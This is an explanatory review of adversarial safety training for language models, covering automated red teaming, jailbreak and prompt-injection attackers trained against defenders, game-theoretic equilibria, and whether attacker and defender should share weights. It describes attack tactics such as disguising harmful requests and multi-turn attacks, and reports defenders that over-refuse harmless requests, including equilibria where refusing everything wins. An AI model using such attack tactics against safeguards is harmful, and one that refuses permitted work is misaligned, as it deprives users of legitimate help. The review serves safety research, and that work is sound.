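# Can a Model Be Its Own Best Adversary in Safety Training?

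## Attackers, defenders and the ways they can be related

Developers increasingly train large language models for safety against an attacker, a model that writes inputs meant to make its opponent misbehave. The opponent, called the defender, learns to behave safely under those attacks while remaining useful. The attacker can be the model in training, a copy of it, an earlier model from the same company, or a model from another company. The choice matters because a defender learns mostly from the attacks it meets. A weakness that the attacker never finds stays in the finished model, where someone else may find it later. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has already used such an attacker to harden its production model GPT-5.6.

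### Red teaming and how to score it

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats.

Red teamers mostly attack language models with jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to help with something its rules require it to refuse, often by rewording the request or wrapping it in fiction. A prompt injection plants instructions that conflict with what the developer or the user asked for. Wallace and colleagues distinguish direct injections, which the user types hoping to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones. An indirect injection is placed in third-party material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads during a task.

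Either way, a judge, which can be a model or a program, decides who won and so sets the rewards. For some injections, a short program is enough, such as one that checks whether a secret code appears in the reply. Deciding whether an answer gave real help with a crime usually takes another language model, which also makes mistakes.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the defender misbehaves. Whether researchers count attempts or test cases can change the rate greatly. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, counted the share of single replies that a classifier marked as offensive. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, allowed up to 25 tries at each harmful request and counted a success if any try worked. An attack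 that works 4% of the time on one try would work at least once in 25 independent tries about 64% of the time. The same defender can therefore look much safer in one paper than in another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that are not comparable.

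A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so that rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a rival defence, LLM-LAT, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The defence nearly eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

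### Attack, patch, repeat

At first, people wrote the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early red teaming. Human attackers are slow and expensive, and the same year Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model instead. Their attacker was Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), and their target was a chatbot built on the same model. The attacker generated questions, the target answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. An attacker with no special training generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

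To get a more forceful attacker they turned to reinforcement learning, which the later work on co-training also relies on. The model samples some text and a judge scores it. An update to the weights then makes high-scoring text likelier and low-scoring text less likely, and the process starts over. Left alone, it tends to degrade the model's prose, or to find one trick and repeat it. Designers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. The quantity to maximise, on average over samples, is

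R(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the input, y is the sampled text and R is the judge's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of distance between two probability distributions, so researchers call this the KL penalty.

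With the weakest penalty that Perez and colleagues tried, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, so the attacker learned to generate little else.

Their experiments stopped at finding failures. For later repair, they suggested deleting offending passages from the training data, blocking phrases, or training the target on the cases it had failed. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe a repeated version of this last repair as standard practice: train an attacker, train the defender on its attacks, and alternate until some stopping rule applies. Liu and colleagues object that each side in this loop overfits to its current opponent and learns little that carries over to others. The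 attacker refines exploits that the defender's next round of training will block, while the defender is always one round behind.

There is decent evidence for this on the attacker's side. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) ran 24 rounds of training and measured how much of the attacks' variety remained. At round 12, the measure was 0.496 against a frozen defender and 0.891 against one that kept learning. Updating the defender only delayed the loss of variety. Tava attributes this loss mainly to rewarding only success, so updating the opponent is at best a partial fix for the "invisible" problem. Wallace and colleagues also tried training an attacker alone and found that it did better against its own training opponent but worse against others, though they give no figures. Liu and colleagues trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. It soon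 handled that set almost perfectly, but it did worse on most outside benchmarks than a defender trained against a live opponent.

In co-training, the attacker and defender train together, and each adapts to the other. Perez and colleagues proposed this in 2022, by analogy with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images or text that another can't distinguish from real examples.

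### The game they play

When the attacker and defender both learn, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, and researchers describe this using terms from game theory. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose there are two styles of attack, A and B, and a defender can guard mainly against one of them. The cells below show invented attack success rates.

| | Attacker uses style A | Attacker uses style B |
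|---|---|---|
| Defender guards against A | 10% | 50% |
| Defender guards against B | 50% | 10% |

The attacker's payoff is the number in the cell, and the defender's is the negative of that number. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. If the defender guards against A, the attacker's best response is B. The defender's best response is then to guard against B, which makes A the attacker's best response again, and the cycle repeats. Real training runs can cycle in a similar way.

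In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. None of the four cells is an equilibrium. But a language model samples its output, so it can choose between strategies at random. If each side picks each of its two options half the time, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time, and this is an equilibrium.

If we add a third row for a defender that refuses every request, both of its cells read 0%. The defender can do no better and the attacker can't raise the score, so refusing everything becomes the equilibrium. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) proves that zero-sum red-teaming games between language models can have useless equilibria of this kind. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem carries over to attacks spread across a long conversation. Reaching an equilibrium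 therefore doesn't prove that the defender is good, because that depends on what the game rewards.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by having the attacker also send harmless requests that look suspicious, and rewarding it when the defender refuses one. Paulus and colleagues also use harmless requests but drop the zero-sum rule. They point out that under that rule, an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. They reward their attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless request as harmful.

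The same table can also describe an experiment in which the columns are two trained attackers and each row is the defender that trained with one of them. The two 10% cells then pair each attacker with the defender it trained with, and the two 50% cells pair it with the other defender. Cross-play means testing attackers against defenders they did not train with, including earlier and later checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model in training). A developer who tested each defender only against its training partner would report 10% and miss the 50% result for the other attacker.

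### From the same weights to a stranger

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) sorts attacker-defender methods into those that train separate models and those that alternate the roles within one model. This is a reasonable first division, but an attacker and defender can also be related in several ways that fall between being the same model and being unrelated models.

In the closest relation, the attacker and defender share one set of parameters and differ only in their instructions. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam works this way, as does the method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026). Any update made for one role also changes the other.

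Adapters let the attacker and defender share a model without sharing all their weights. Both roles run on one frozen base, a model whose weights no longer change, and each role has its own small set of extra trainable weights. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, the largest version for a 14-billion-parameter model adds about 250 million parameters, or about 2%. *Reflections and Fragments* uses the same arrangement on newer bases of up to 35 billion parameters.

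The attacker and defender can be separate, full copies of the same starting model, which then diverge during training. Paulus and colleagues started both from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. They could not do the same with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, because its safety training makes it refuse to write attacks, so they used a version of that model without the refusals as the attacker. Stronger safety training therefore makes a model harder to use as its own attacker.

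The next closest relation is between a predecessor and its successor, as when OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Models of one family are usually a little further apart, with the same maker and a similar recipe but perhaps a different size. Unrelated models are the furthest apart, though their training data may still include much of the same internet text. Shared lineage means having a common base model or family but separate parameters, and it covers everything between shared weights and unrelated models. Papers use "self-play" for different relations. Liu and colleagues use it for one model in both roles, while Wallace and colleagues use it for an attacker and a group of defenders that train at the same time as separate models.

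The hunch that an attacker benefits from being related to its target is as old as automated red teaming. Perez and colleagues expected a "large overlap" between the problems a model has and the problems the same model can find as an attacker. They offered a single example, in which the attacker asked about an entity whose email address the target had memorised. They also warned that language models pick up biases from their training data, and that a biased attacker leaves whole categories of question thinly covered. This raises the opposite worry, that an attacker trained on the same data as the defender may seldom ask about exactly the things the defender never learned to handle.

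Either idea is hard to test because related models also tend to have similar abilities. Panfilov and colleagues ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, within and across model families. Stronger models made better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target's general ability exceeded the attacker's. A copy of the defender starts at roughly the defender's own level, so it will attack more successfully than a weak unrelated model and less successfully than a strong one, for reasons that may have nothing to do with relatedness. A fair test of relatedness therefore has to hold ability fixed.

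### What "best" could mean

A developer who asks for the best adversary may want the one that finds the most failures. That could mean the most failures in total or the most kinds of failure, and the attacker with the "invisible" questions found a great many failures of very few kinds. Or the developer may want the adversary that finds failures with the least computer memory, the least training time or the fewest queries to the defender. Wallace and colleagues found, for instance, that an attacker that refined its attack after seeing the defender's replies succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on independent tries.

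In the remaining sense, the best adversary is the one that leaves the defender safest against outside attackers. This sense matters most once a model is in public use because, as Perez and colleagues note, an outsider needs only one attack to succeed, while the developer has to guard against all of them. It is also the hardest to measure, and a high attack success rate is a poor proxy for it. Reinforcement learning compares better samples with worse ones, so if the attacker wins or loses every exchange, all the replies get the same score and training has no better reply to reinforce. For a related reason, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains the attacker in graded stages, to keep the defender from dominating once the two train together.

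Researchers disagree about which relation serves these ends. Liu and colleagues use a single model in both roles, so that attack and defence improve together with little extra overhead. La Malfa and colleagues, in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that the two roles need separate weights, because training one set of weights towards opposite goals weakens the attacker. Wallace and colleagues emphasise variety, arguing that a strong attacker needs many different opponents because otherwise it learns to beat one of them and little else.

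## The case for one model in both roles

Liu and colleagues make the fullest case for shared weights with Self-RedTeam, in which one network writes an attack, replies to it and learns from both turns. In a talk about the work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, co-author Natasha Jaques explained why they expect an attacker to find more weaknesses when the defender keeps learning than when it stays fixed. Once an attack succeeds, training teaches the defender to resist it. That attack then stops earning rewards, so the attacker has to look for another, and Jaques expects this search to cover every kind of attack eventually.

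### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round begins with a seed, a plain request from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and the other half are benign but similar in form. For example, one harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and one benign seed is a request for a program that reads public government files.

The model first gets the attacker's instructions and a seed request. It reasons privately about how to disguise the request, then writes the disguised version. A harmful request should become stealthier but remain harmful, and a benign one should look suspicious but remain benign. The same model then gets the defender's instructions and the rewritten prompt, without the attacker's reasoning, and again reasons privately before it replies. Half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged, so it practises on plain requests too.

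The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses the same number for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses points for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker's total is the negative of the defender's. If each amount is one point, the defender's total is as follows.

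| | Defender refuses | Defender gives a harmless answer | Defender gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign prompt | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Without the benign seeds in the bottom row, a model that refused every prompt would always get the top score. The attacker could defeat this safeguard by turning benign seeds into harmful requests, so it also earns a reward when the judge's label for the rewritten prompt matches the seed's. Both roles also earn a reward for keeping their reasoning and answer in the required format.

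Both roles' scores then update the same weights, which causes a problem if the scores are averaged together. Reinforcement learning uses the advantage of a sample, roughly how far its score lies above or below the average. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1, and the defender wins 90% of rounds. The average over both roles is 0, so nine in ten replies score above average and nine in ten attacks score below it. The update would mostly reinforce the defender's replies and suppress the attacker's prompts, regardless of their quality.

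Liu and colleagues therefore normalise each role's advantages separately:

normalised advantage = (advantage − mean for that role) / standard deviation for that role

In the example, the attacker's mean is −0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6. A rare successful attack now counts as +3 and a failed one as about −0.33. For the defender, a rare loss counts as −3 and a win as about +0.33. So each role learns most from the rounds with the unusual result. Liu and colleagues call this step critical for a single model with two opposite rewards, though they give no figures for training without it.

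### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the game. The judge gives each reply a reward between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply earns −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a bare refusal earns exactly 0. The defender maximises the average reward and the attacker minimises it. Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe. The proof needs only the definition of an equilibrium:

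1. Call the defender's average reward at equilibrium V. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would earn 0. At an equilibrium no switch can help, so V is at least 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending a single prompt every time. This can't help either, so the defender's expected reward on that prompt is at least V, and therefore at least 0.
3. Step 2 works for any prompt. If the defender always gave the same reply to a given prompt, that reply could not be unsafe, because it would earn −1.

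The third step is weaker for a real language model, which samples its replies. For example, a defender might answer a prompt well half the time, earning +1, and dangerously half the time, earning −1. Its expected reward is 0, which the equilibrium allows if V is 0. If the equilibrium attacker never sends that prompt, the defender has no incentive to improve its answers. The theorem therefore bounds only the average reward, and individual replies can still be unsafe. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of equilibrium to cover every reply the defender might give.

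"Safe" here also means safe according to the judge, so the theorem's guarantee is subject to the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training will reach one.

The actual training game differs from the simplified one because it penalises refusals of benign prompts. Liu and colleagues treat that penalty as a restriction on which defenders are allowed, and they argue that the theorem still holds. But a defender that refuses everything violates the restriction, so step 1 can no longer use it. The proof needs a fallback defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely. Such a strategy exists in theory, but it is much harder for a network to learn than blanket refusal. The proof also assumes that unsafe replies score below 0. In the table above, a harmful answer to a benign prompt scores 0, so that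 assumption fails unless the penalty for harm is larger than the penalty for a wrong refusal.

The proof does not depend on shared weights. Each step changes one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed, which is easier to do with two networks than with one.

### How much safer the models became

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Attack success is the share of disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak that got a harmful reply, with one reply per prompt. Compliance is the share of benign but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered. The chat score is the model's win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary requests, as judged by another model.

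| Training | Attack success | Compliance | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender-only with chat fine-tuning | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with chat fine-tuning | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

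Self-play cut attack success to about half the rate of defender-only training, which uses reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. However, the self-play model's chat score fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The defender-only model's score fell almost as much, so training with an attacker probably isn't the cause. Liu and colleagues restored the chat score by mixing in 30,000 examples of ordinary conversation, with answers written by the original model. This also undid some of the safety improvement, narrowing self-play's lead over defender-only training from 24 percentage points to 13.

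The last row suggests that the private reasoning format caused much of the drop in chat score. Without it, self-play kept its chat score with no extra fine-tuning and resisted attacks better than the full method. But after self-play without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the suspicious-looking benign prompts, compared with 93.6% after the full method.

Self-play has its clearest lead on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds, although the test used a different part of the dataset. When both methods included chat fine-tuning, the 14B models were nearly level on a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet, at 10.6% for self-play and 10.4% for defender-only training. On the disguised prompts of HarmBench, another standard test, self-play did better, at 6.4% against 8.4%. The 7B models were level on those prompts, at about 16%.

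The headline figure of "up to 95%" fewer harmful replies matches Llama-3.1-8B's result on undisguised harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The reductions were smaller on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, ranging from 38% to 68% across the four models that already had ordinary safety training.

Self-play produced more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a frozen defender, using GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the frozen defender wrapped the request in a detailed story 86.3% of the time, while no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of the self-play attacks. On a measure of how many tactics an attacker uses regularly, the self-play attacker scored 4.6 and the other 1.9. Only about 60% of the prompts from the attacker with the frozen defender kept the intent of the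 seed prompts they came from, so some of its success came from changing the task.

They also report that the untrained base model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was 24.7 on self-play attacks and 8.6 on a comparison set. The main text attributes the comparison set to the attacker with the frozen defender, but the appendix shows that the base model generated it. The figures therefore show that training changed the attacks a lot, but not that self-play changed them more than ordinary attacker training would have. Odd or clumsy wording would also raise perplexity.

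The self-play defender performed poorly at first but improved during training until almost all its replies were harmless, while the attacker succeeded less often. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training was heading towards the safe region that the theorem describes. The same results would appear if the attacker had become worse at attacking, so their interpretation needs support from tests with outside attackers.

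WildGuard set the rewards and also scored several of the tests, so the models might have learned to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. To check, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still scored it with WildGuard. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, lower than the 48.9% after training with WildGuard. If the gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's quirks, training with WildGuard would have produced the lower rate. The models also improved on the tests with outside attackers, which were judged by the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o. These results make it unlikely that a quirk of WildGuard explains the improvement, though several judges could share a blind spot.

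The weakest result for the 7B model came against X-Teaming, a system in which GPT-4o plans an attack and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model carries it out over three turns of conversation. The attack's success rate fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four requests on a test of 50 harmful ones. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why it helps less when an attacker spreads a request over several turns. Against the 3B model, the attack's success rate fell further, from 88% to 62%.

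### What sharing adds

Liu and colleagues' main comparisons set self-play against two other runs, one that trains an attacker against a frozen defender and one that trains a defender with no attacker. Self-play adds both an opponent that adapts and shared weights, so neither comparison isolates the effect of sharing weights. Self-play also produces 50% more training samples than the defender-only run. The only reinforcement-learning prompts that Liu and colleagues describe are the plain seeds, so the defender-only model may never have practised on a disguised attack. The results are good evidence for training with an attacker that adapts, but they can't show that the attacker should be the same network as the defender.

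The appendices report no run with a separately trained pair of models. Appendix B.1 deals only with how the theorem relates to the extra rewards, and another appendix explains the choice of a single model.

One reason given for using a single model is that it saves memory. A second full network would double the memory needed, or force the developer to keep moving weights on and off the processors. With one network, self-play needed no more memory than defender-only training. On Qwen2.5-7B with four H200 processors, self-play took 2 hours 14 minutes and defender-only training took 1 hour 33 minutes, a 44% increase that roughly matches the increase in samples. The memory saving helps a laboratory with few processors, but it is smaller if the alternative is a pair of small adapters on one frozen base model.

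The other reason is safety. Liu and colleagues argue that if both roles start from the same model, the model can find and correct its own blind spots, whereas an external attacker might teach it to resist only that attacker's habits. This is plausible, but it only supports giving both roles the same starting point, which two copies of one model would have even if they didn't share weights afterwards.

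With shared weights, the attacker also sometimes refused to write the attack. Llama-3.1-8B refused in 25.3% of 4,527 sampled cases, while the Qwen models refused in about 0.1% or fewer. Liu et al. attribute the refusals to Llama's original safety training, which carries over to the attacker because both roles use the same weights. They regard the problem as minor because the defender still improved. Wen et al. and La Malfa et al. think the problem is more fundamental, because the two roles pull the shared weights in opposite directions.

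### A direct comparison in Safety Self-Play

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* includes the comparison that Self-RedTeam lacks. Its system, Safety Self-Play, also uses the same weights for attacker and defender. A language model scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full help with the harmful goal). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1.

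The main addition is reflective experience replay, a memory of past failures. When the attacker's reward falls below 0.5, the system stores the harmful goal that it failed to turn into a working attack. When the defender's reward falls below 0.5, the system stores the attack that got through. Later training steps draw on both stores, choosing the cases with the highest priority:

priority = (1 − r) + c · √( ln N / (n + 1) )

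Here r is the reward from the most recent attempt at the case, n is how many times training has replayed it, N is the number of cases in the store, and c is a constant set to √2. The first term favours cases that still go badly, and the second favours cases that training has rarely replayed. A case leaves the store once its reward reaches the threshold.

The memory is meant to stop the model from forgetting what it learned earlier while it adapts to its latest opponent. The two rewards swung back and forth around 0.5 without the memory, but both rose over time once it was added. Since the two rewards from a single exchange add up to 1, they can't both rise on that exchange, so the joint improvement probably comes from the replayed failures.

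Six outside attack methods succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time before training, and between 1.3% and 3.0% afterwards. An attack counted as a success if the reply scored 3 or more. The attacker also did about as well against other companies' models as Jailbreak-R1, a dedicated attacker with an explicit reward for variety. It succeeded 59.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5, compared with 57.5% and 32.0% for Jailbreak-R1.

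In the direct test, two independent networks took the two roles and still trained against each other. The six attacks' average success rate against Qwen2.5-7B was 6.2% with separate networks and 2.0% with a single network in both roles. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 5.9% and 2.1%. The single network did better in all 24 combinations of four models and six attacks, and splitting the roles hurt more than removing the replay memory did.

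This is the best evidence in favour of shared weights, but it has a serious gap. The training goals were all harmful, so a model could lower its attack success rate by refusing more. The shared model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, which was fewer than four rival defences refused. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* gives no such figure for the separate pair, which may have been more vulnerable partly because it was more willing to answer. It also doesn't report how much training each of the two networks received, or whether anyone adjusted the settings to suit them. One result for the shared version of another model, Vicuna-7B, is 5.1% in one table and 10.1% in another. Repeating the comparison with matched training and a measure of over-refusal would resolve much of the uncertainty.

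### Adding a third role

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-play" for a looser arrangement. Its attacker, defender and judge start from the same Qwen3 model but are separate networks. Training updates the attacker, then the defender, then the judge.

Tan and colleagues train the judge because they doubt that a fixed one can stay reliable as attacks and replies change. The judge sorts replies into unsafe ones, plain refusals and safe answers that give useful guidance, which earn the defender −1, 0 and +1 respectively. Its training labels come from a vote among several other models. The attacker earns rewards for beating several defenders, some from other model families, and for keeping the meaning of the original request. It loses reward for repeating itself.

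After ten rounds of training, attack success against the 14B defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024. Its scores on tests of reasoning, coding and science barely changed. By the end, the 14B judge classified 98.2% of test replies correctly, but the 4B judge classified only 56.2% correctly, up from 48.2%. Smaller defenders therefore learned from a judge that was wrong almost half the time on the test set. Liu and colleagues assume in their theorem that this kind of error doesn't occur.

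Tan and colleagues also tested what keeps the attacks varied. They scored the variety of 1,000 attacks, with higher scores meaning less repetition. The full system scored 0.588. The score fell to 0.514 when they removed the penalty for repetition, to 0.156 when they trained the attacker alone with the penalty, and to 0.004 when they trained it alone without the penalty. That last attacker beat a weak Nvidia model 98.2% of the time but Meta's Llama-3.1-8B only 0.2% of the time, compared with 85.4% and 6.6% for the attacker from the full system.

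Live opponents therefore preserved variety here without shared weights. So the variety in Self-RedTeam's attacks probably also came mainly from the changing defender, and two separate networks could probably have produced much of it.

Tan and colleagues leave open whether one network could play all three roles. They expect the roles would conflict, since training a model to attack would probably make it less safe, and training it to defend could weaken its attacks.

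## The case that shared weights weaken the attacker

Tan and colleagues suspected that opposing roles would conflict inside one network. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues try to prove this about Self-RedTeam. They argue that shared weights stop the attacker from putting real pressure on the defender. They also argue that the game behind Self-RedTeam can end with a useless defender, but that argument concerns the rewards, so it would apply equally to two separate networks.

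### Refusing everything as an equilibrium

La Malfa and colleagues start from the rewards assumed in Theorem 1, Self-RedTeam's safety guarantee. If the attacker can send a harmful or harmless request, and a good answer to a harmless one earns +1, the defender's rewards in this zero-sum game are as follows.

| | Attacker sends a harmful request | Attacker sends a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Defender refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
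| Defender answers everything | −1 | +1 |
| Defender refuses only harmful requests | 0 | +1 |

If the attacker always sends harmful requests, no defender can score above 0. A defender that refuses everything scores exactly 0, and the attacker can't lower that by switching to harmless requests, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium. The ideal defender in the bottom row also forms an equilibrium with the same attacker. It scores 0 too, so the rewards don't steer training toward it over the defender that refuses everything.

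A few harmless requests are enough to break the useless equilibrium, though. If 1% of the requests were harmless, the ideal defender would average a reward of 0.01, while blanket refusal would still average 0. La Malfa and colleagues therefore consider only attackers that stay close to a reference attacker, for whose requests no response scores higher than a refusal. They prove that if an attacker's mix of prompts differs from the reference mix by a fraction δ, the defender's average reward changes by at most 2δ, so a few harmless requests give the defender only a weak incentive to become useful.

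This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it doesn't apply to the game Self-RedTeam trains on, which penalises refusals of benign requests. If each reward is worth one point, blanket refusal scores 2 points less than the ideal defender on every benign prompt and the same on harmful ones. A quarter of the training prompts are plain benign requests that the attacker can't change or remove, so blanket refusal always scores at least half a point less on average than the ideal defender. As long as the judge labels those prompts correctly, refusing everything is never a best response, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

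La Malfa and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Self-RedTeam training increased over-refusal only slightly. The three Qwen2.5 models still answered 88.8% to 96.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points less than before.

Separating the weights does not solve the problem either. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender adapters, and refusals of benign WildJailbreak prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for a Qwen model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for a Gemma model. They propose changing the goal to choosing, from the defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst case.

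### Two updates to one set of weights

The argument about sharing starts from the training update. Let x be the attacker's prompt, y the defender's reply and r the defender's reward, so that the attacker's reward is −r. One model π with weights θ writes both x and y. La Malfa and colleagues write the combined update as the average, over many exchanges, of

r · [ ∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x) ]

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the reply likelier, and ∇ log π(x) is the direction that makes the prompt likelier. They then consider the two possible outcomes:

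- If the defender resists, r is positive. The update makes the safe reply likelier and the failed prompt less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles, without discovering stronger ones. They call this self-consistency, because the model's attacks and replies settle into agreement with each other.
- If the attack succeeds, r is negative. The update makes the prompt likelier and the harmful reply less likely. Since both changes act on the same weights, La Malfa and colleagues argue that they collide and leave the model mediocre in both roles.

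With two separate networks, the attacker would still drop failed prompts and repeat successful ones, which is how any attacker improves, and the defender would still reinforce safe replies. If sharing weights does harm, the harm must come from changes meant for one role that also alter the other.

A further problem with the derivation is that the defender's and attacker's objectives always sum to zero. La Malfa and colleagues define the defender's objective J_D(θ) as the average of r and the attacker's objective J_A(θ) as the average of −r, with the same weights θ generating both texts. The gradient of the sum is therefore also zero, and training on it would change nothing.

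The update above is nonzero because it credits each role only for its own text. The defender's reward changes the probability of the reply, and the attacker's reward changes the probability of the prompt. Self-RedTeam trains this way, so the formula describes the training correctly even though it doesn't follow from the stated objectives.

The slip matters for the next step, where La Malfa and colleagues ask how a defender update changes the attacker's objective. For a small step of size η, they give the change as η⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. This is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. With the objectives as defined, the gradients are exact opposites, so the inner product can never be positive and the formula only restates that the game is zero-sum.

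The argument can be repaired by separating the two parts of the update. Let g_D be the average of r ∇ log π(y | x), the part that trains the replies, and let g_A be the average of −r ∇ log π(x), the part that trains the prompts. A defender step then changes the attacker's average reward by about

η · ( ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ − ‖g_D‖² )

The term ‖g_D‖², the squared length of g_D, reflects the defender's improvement and would also be present with separate networks. Only ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ comes from sharing weights. Training the defender weakens the attacks if this term is negative and strengthens them if it is positive. The algebra does not determine the sign.

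An attacker step has the same side effect on the defender. If both roles take a step at once, the side effects cancel, and the defender's average reward against its partner changes by η(‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖²), just as it would with separate weights. So for small steps, a conflict could weaken both roles without affecting the score between them. Detecting it would require tests against other opponents.

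La Malfa and colleagues also leave the role instructions out of their notation and treat this as harmless. Yet those instructions let one network behave as two different policies. Their conclusion that a proper adversarial game "requires distinct policies" therefore doesn't mean that it requires distinct weights. Whether sharing weights weakens the attacker depends on how well a real network keeps the two roles apart.

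An appendix by Liu and colleagues contains a hint that the defender's training leaks into the attacker. They also trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusals had been removed. After self-play, its attacker refused to write 7.2% of the attacks. The defender's training may have taught it to refuse, but they do not report how often it refused before self-play.

### How large is the conflict?

*Reflections and Fragments*, co-written by Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, who also worked on Self-RedTeam, reports the missing measurement. The team had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B play both roles on 250 harmful goals and 250 benign prompts, and computed the update that each role would make to the shared weights. They then compared the two updates by cosine similarity, the inner product adjusted for length, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

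On harmful prompts the average was −0.010, and 66% of exchanges had a negative value, compared with the 50% expected by chance. As a control, the team paired the attacker's update from one exchange with the defender's update from a different one. The average was then about +0.001, so the conflict arises within each exchange. In a second control, the team removed the rewards and had each role make its own text more likely, and the average was +0.059. A prompt and its reply therefore pull the weights in slightly similar directions, and the opposed rewards turn that similarity into a conflict.

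So the conflict is real but small. Applying both updates to the same weights reduced the squared length of the combined update by 0.9%. If the two updates are equally long, each role makes about 1% less progress per step than it would alone. Self-RedTeam scores each exchange once, at the end, and the team found a larger conflict of −0.057 when they used only the final verdict as the reward. With that conflict, each role would make nearly 6% less progress per step.

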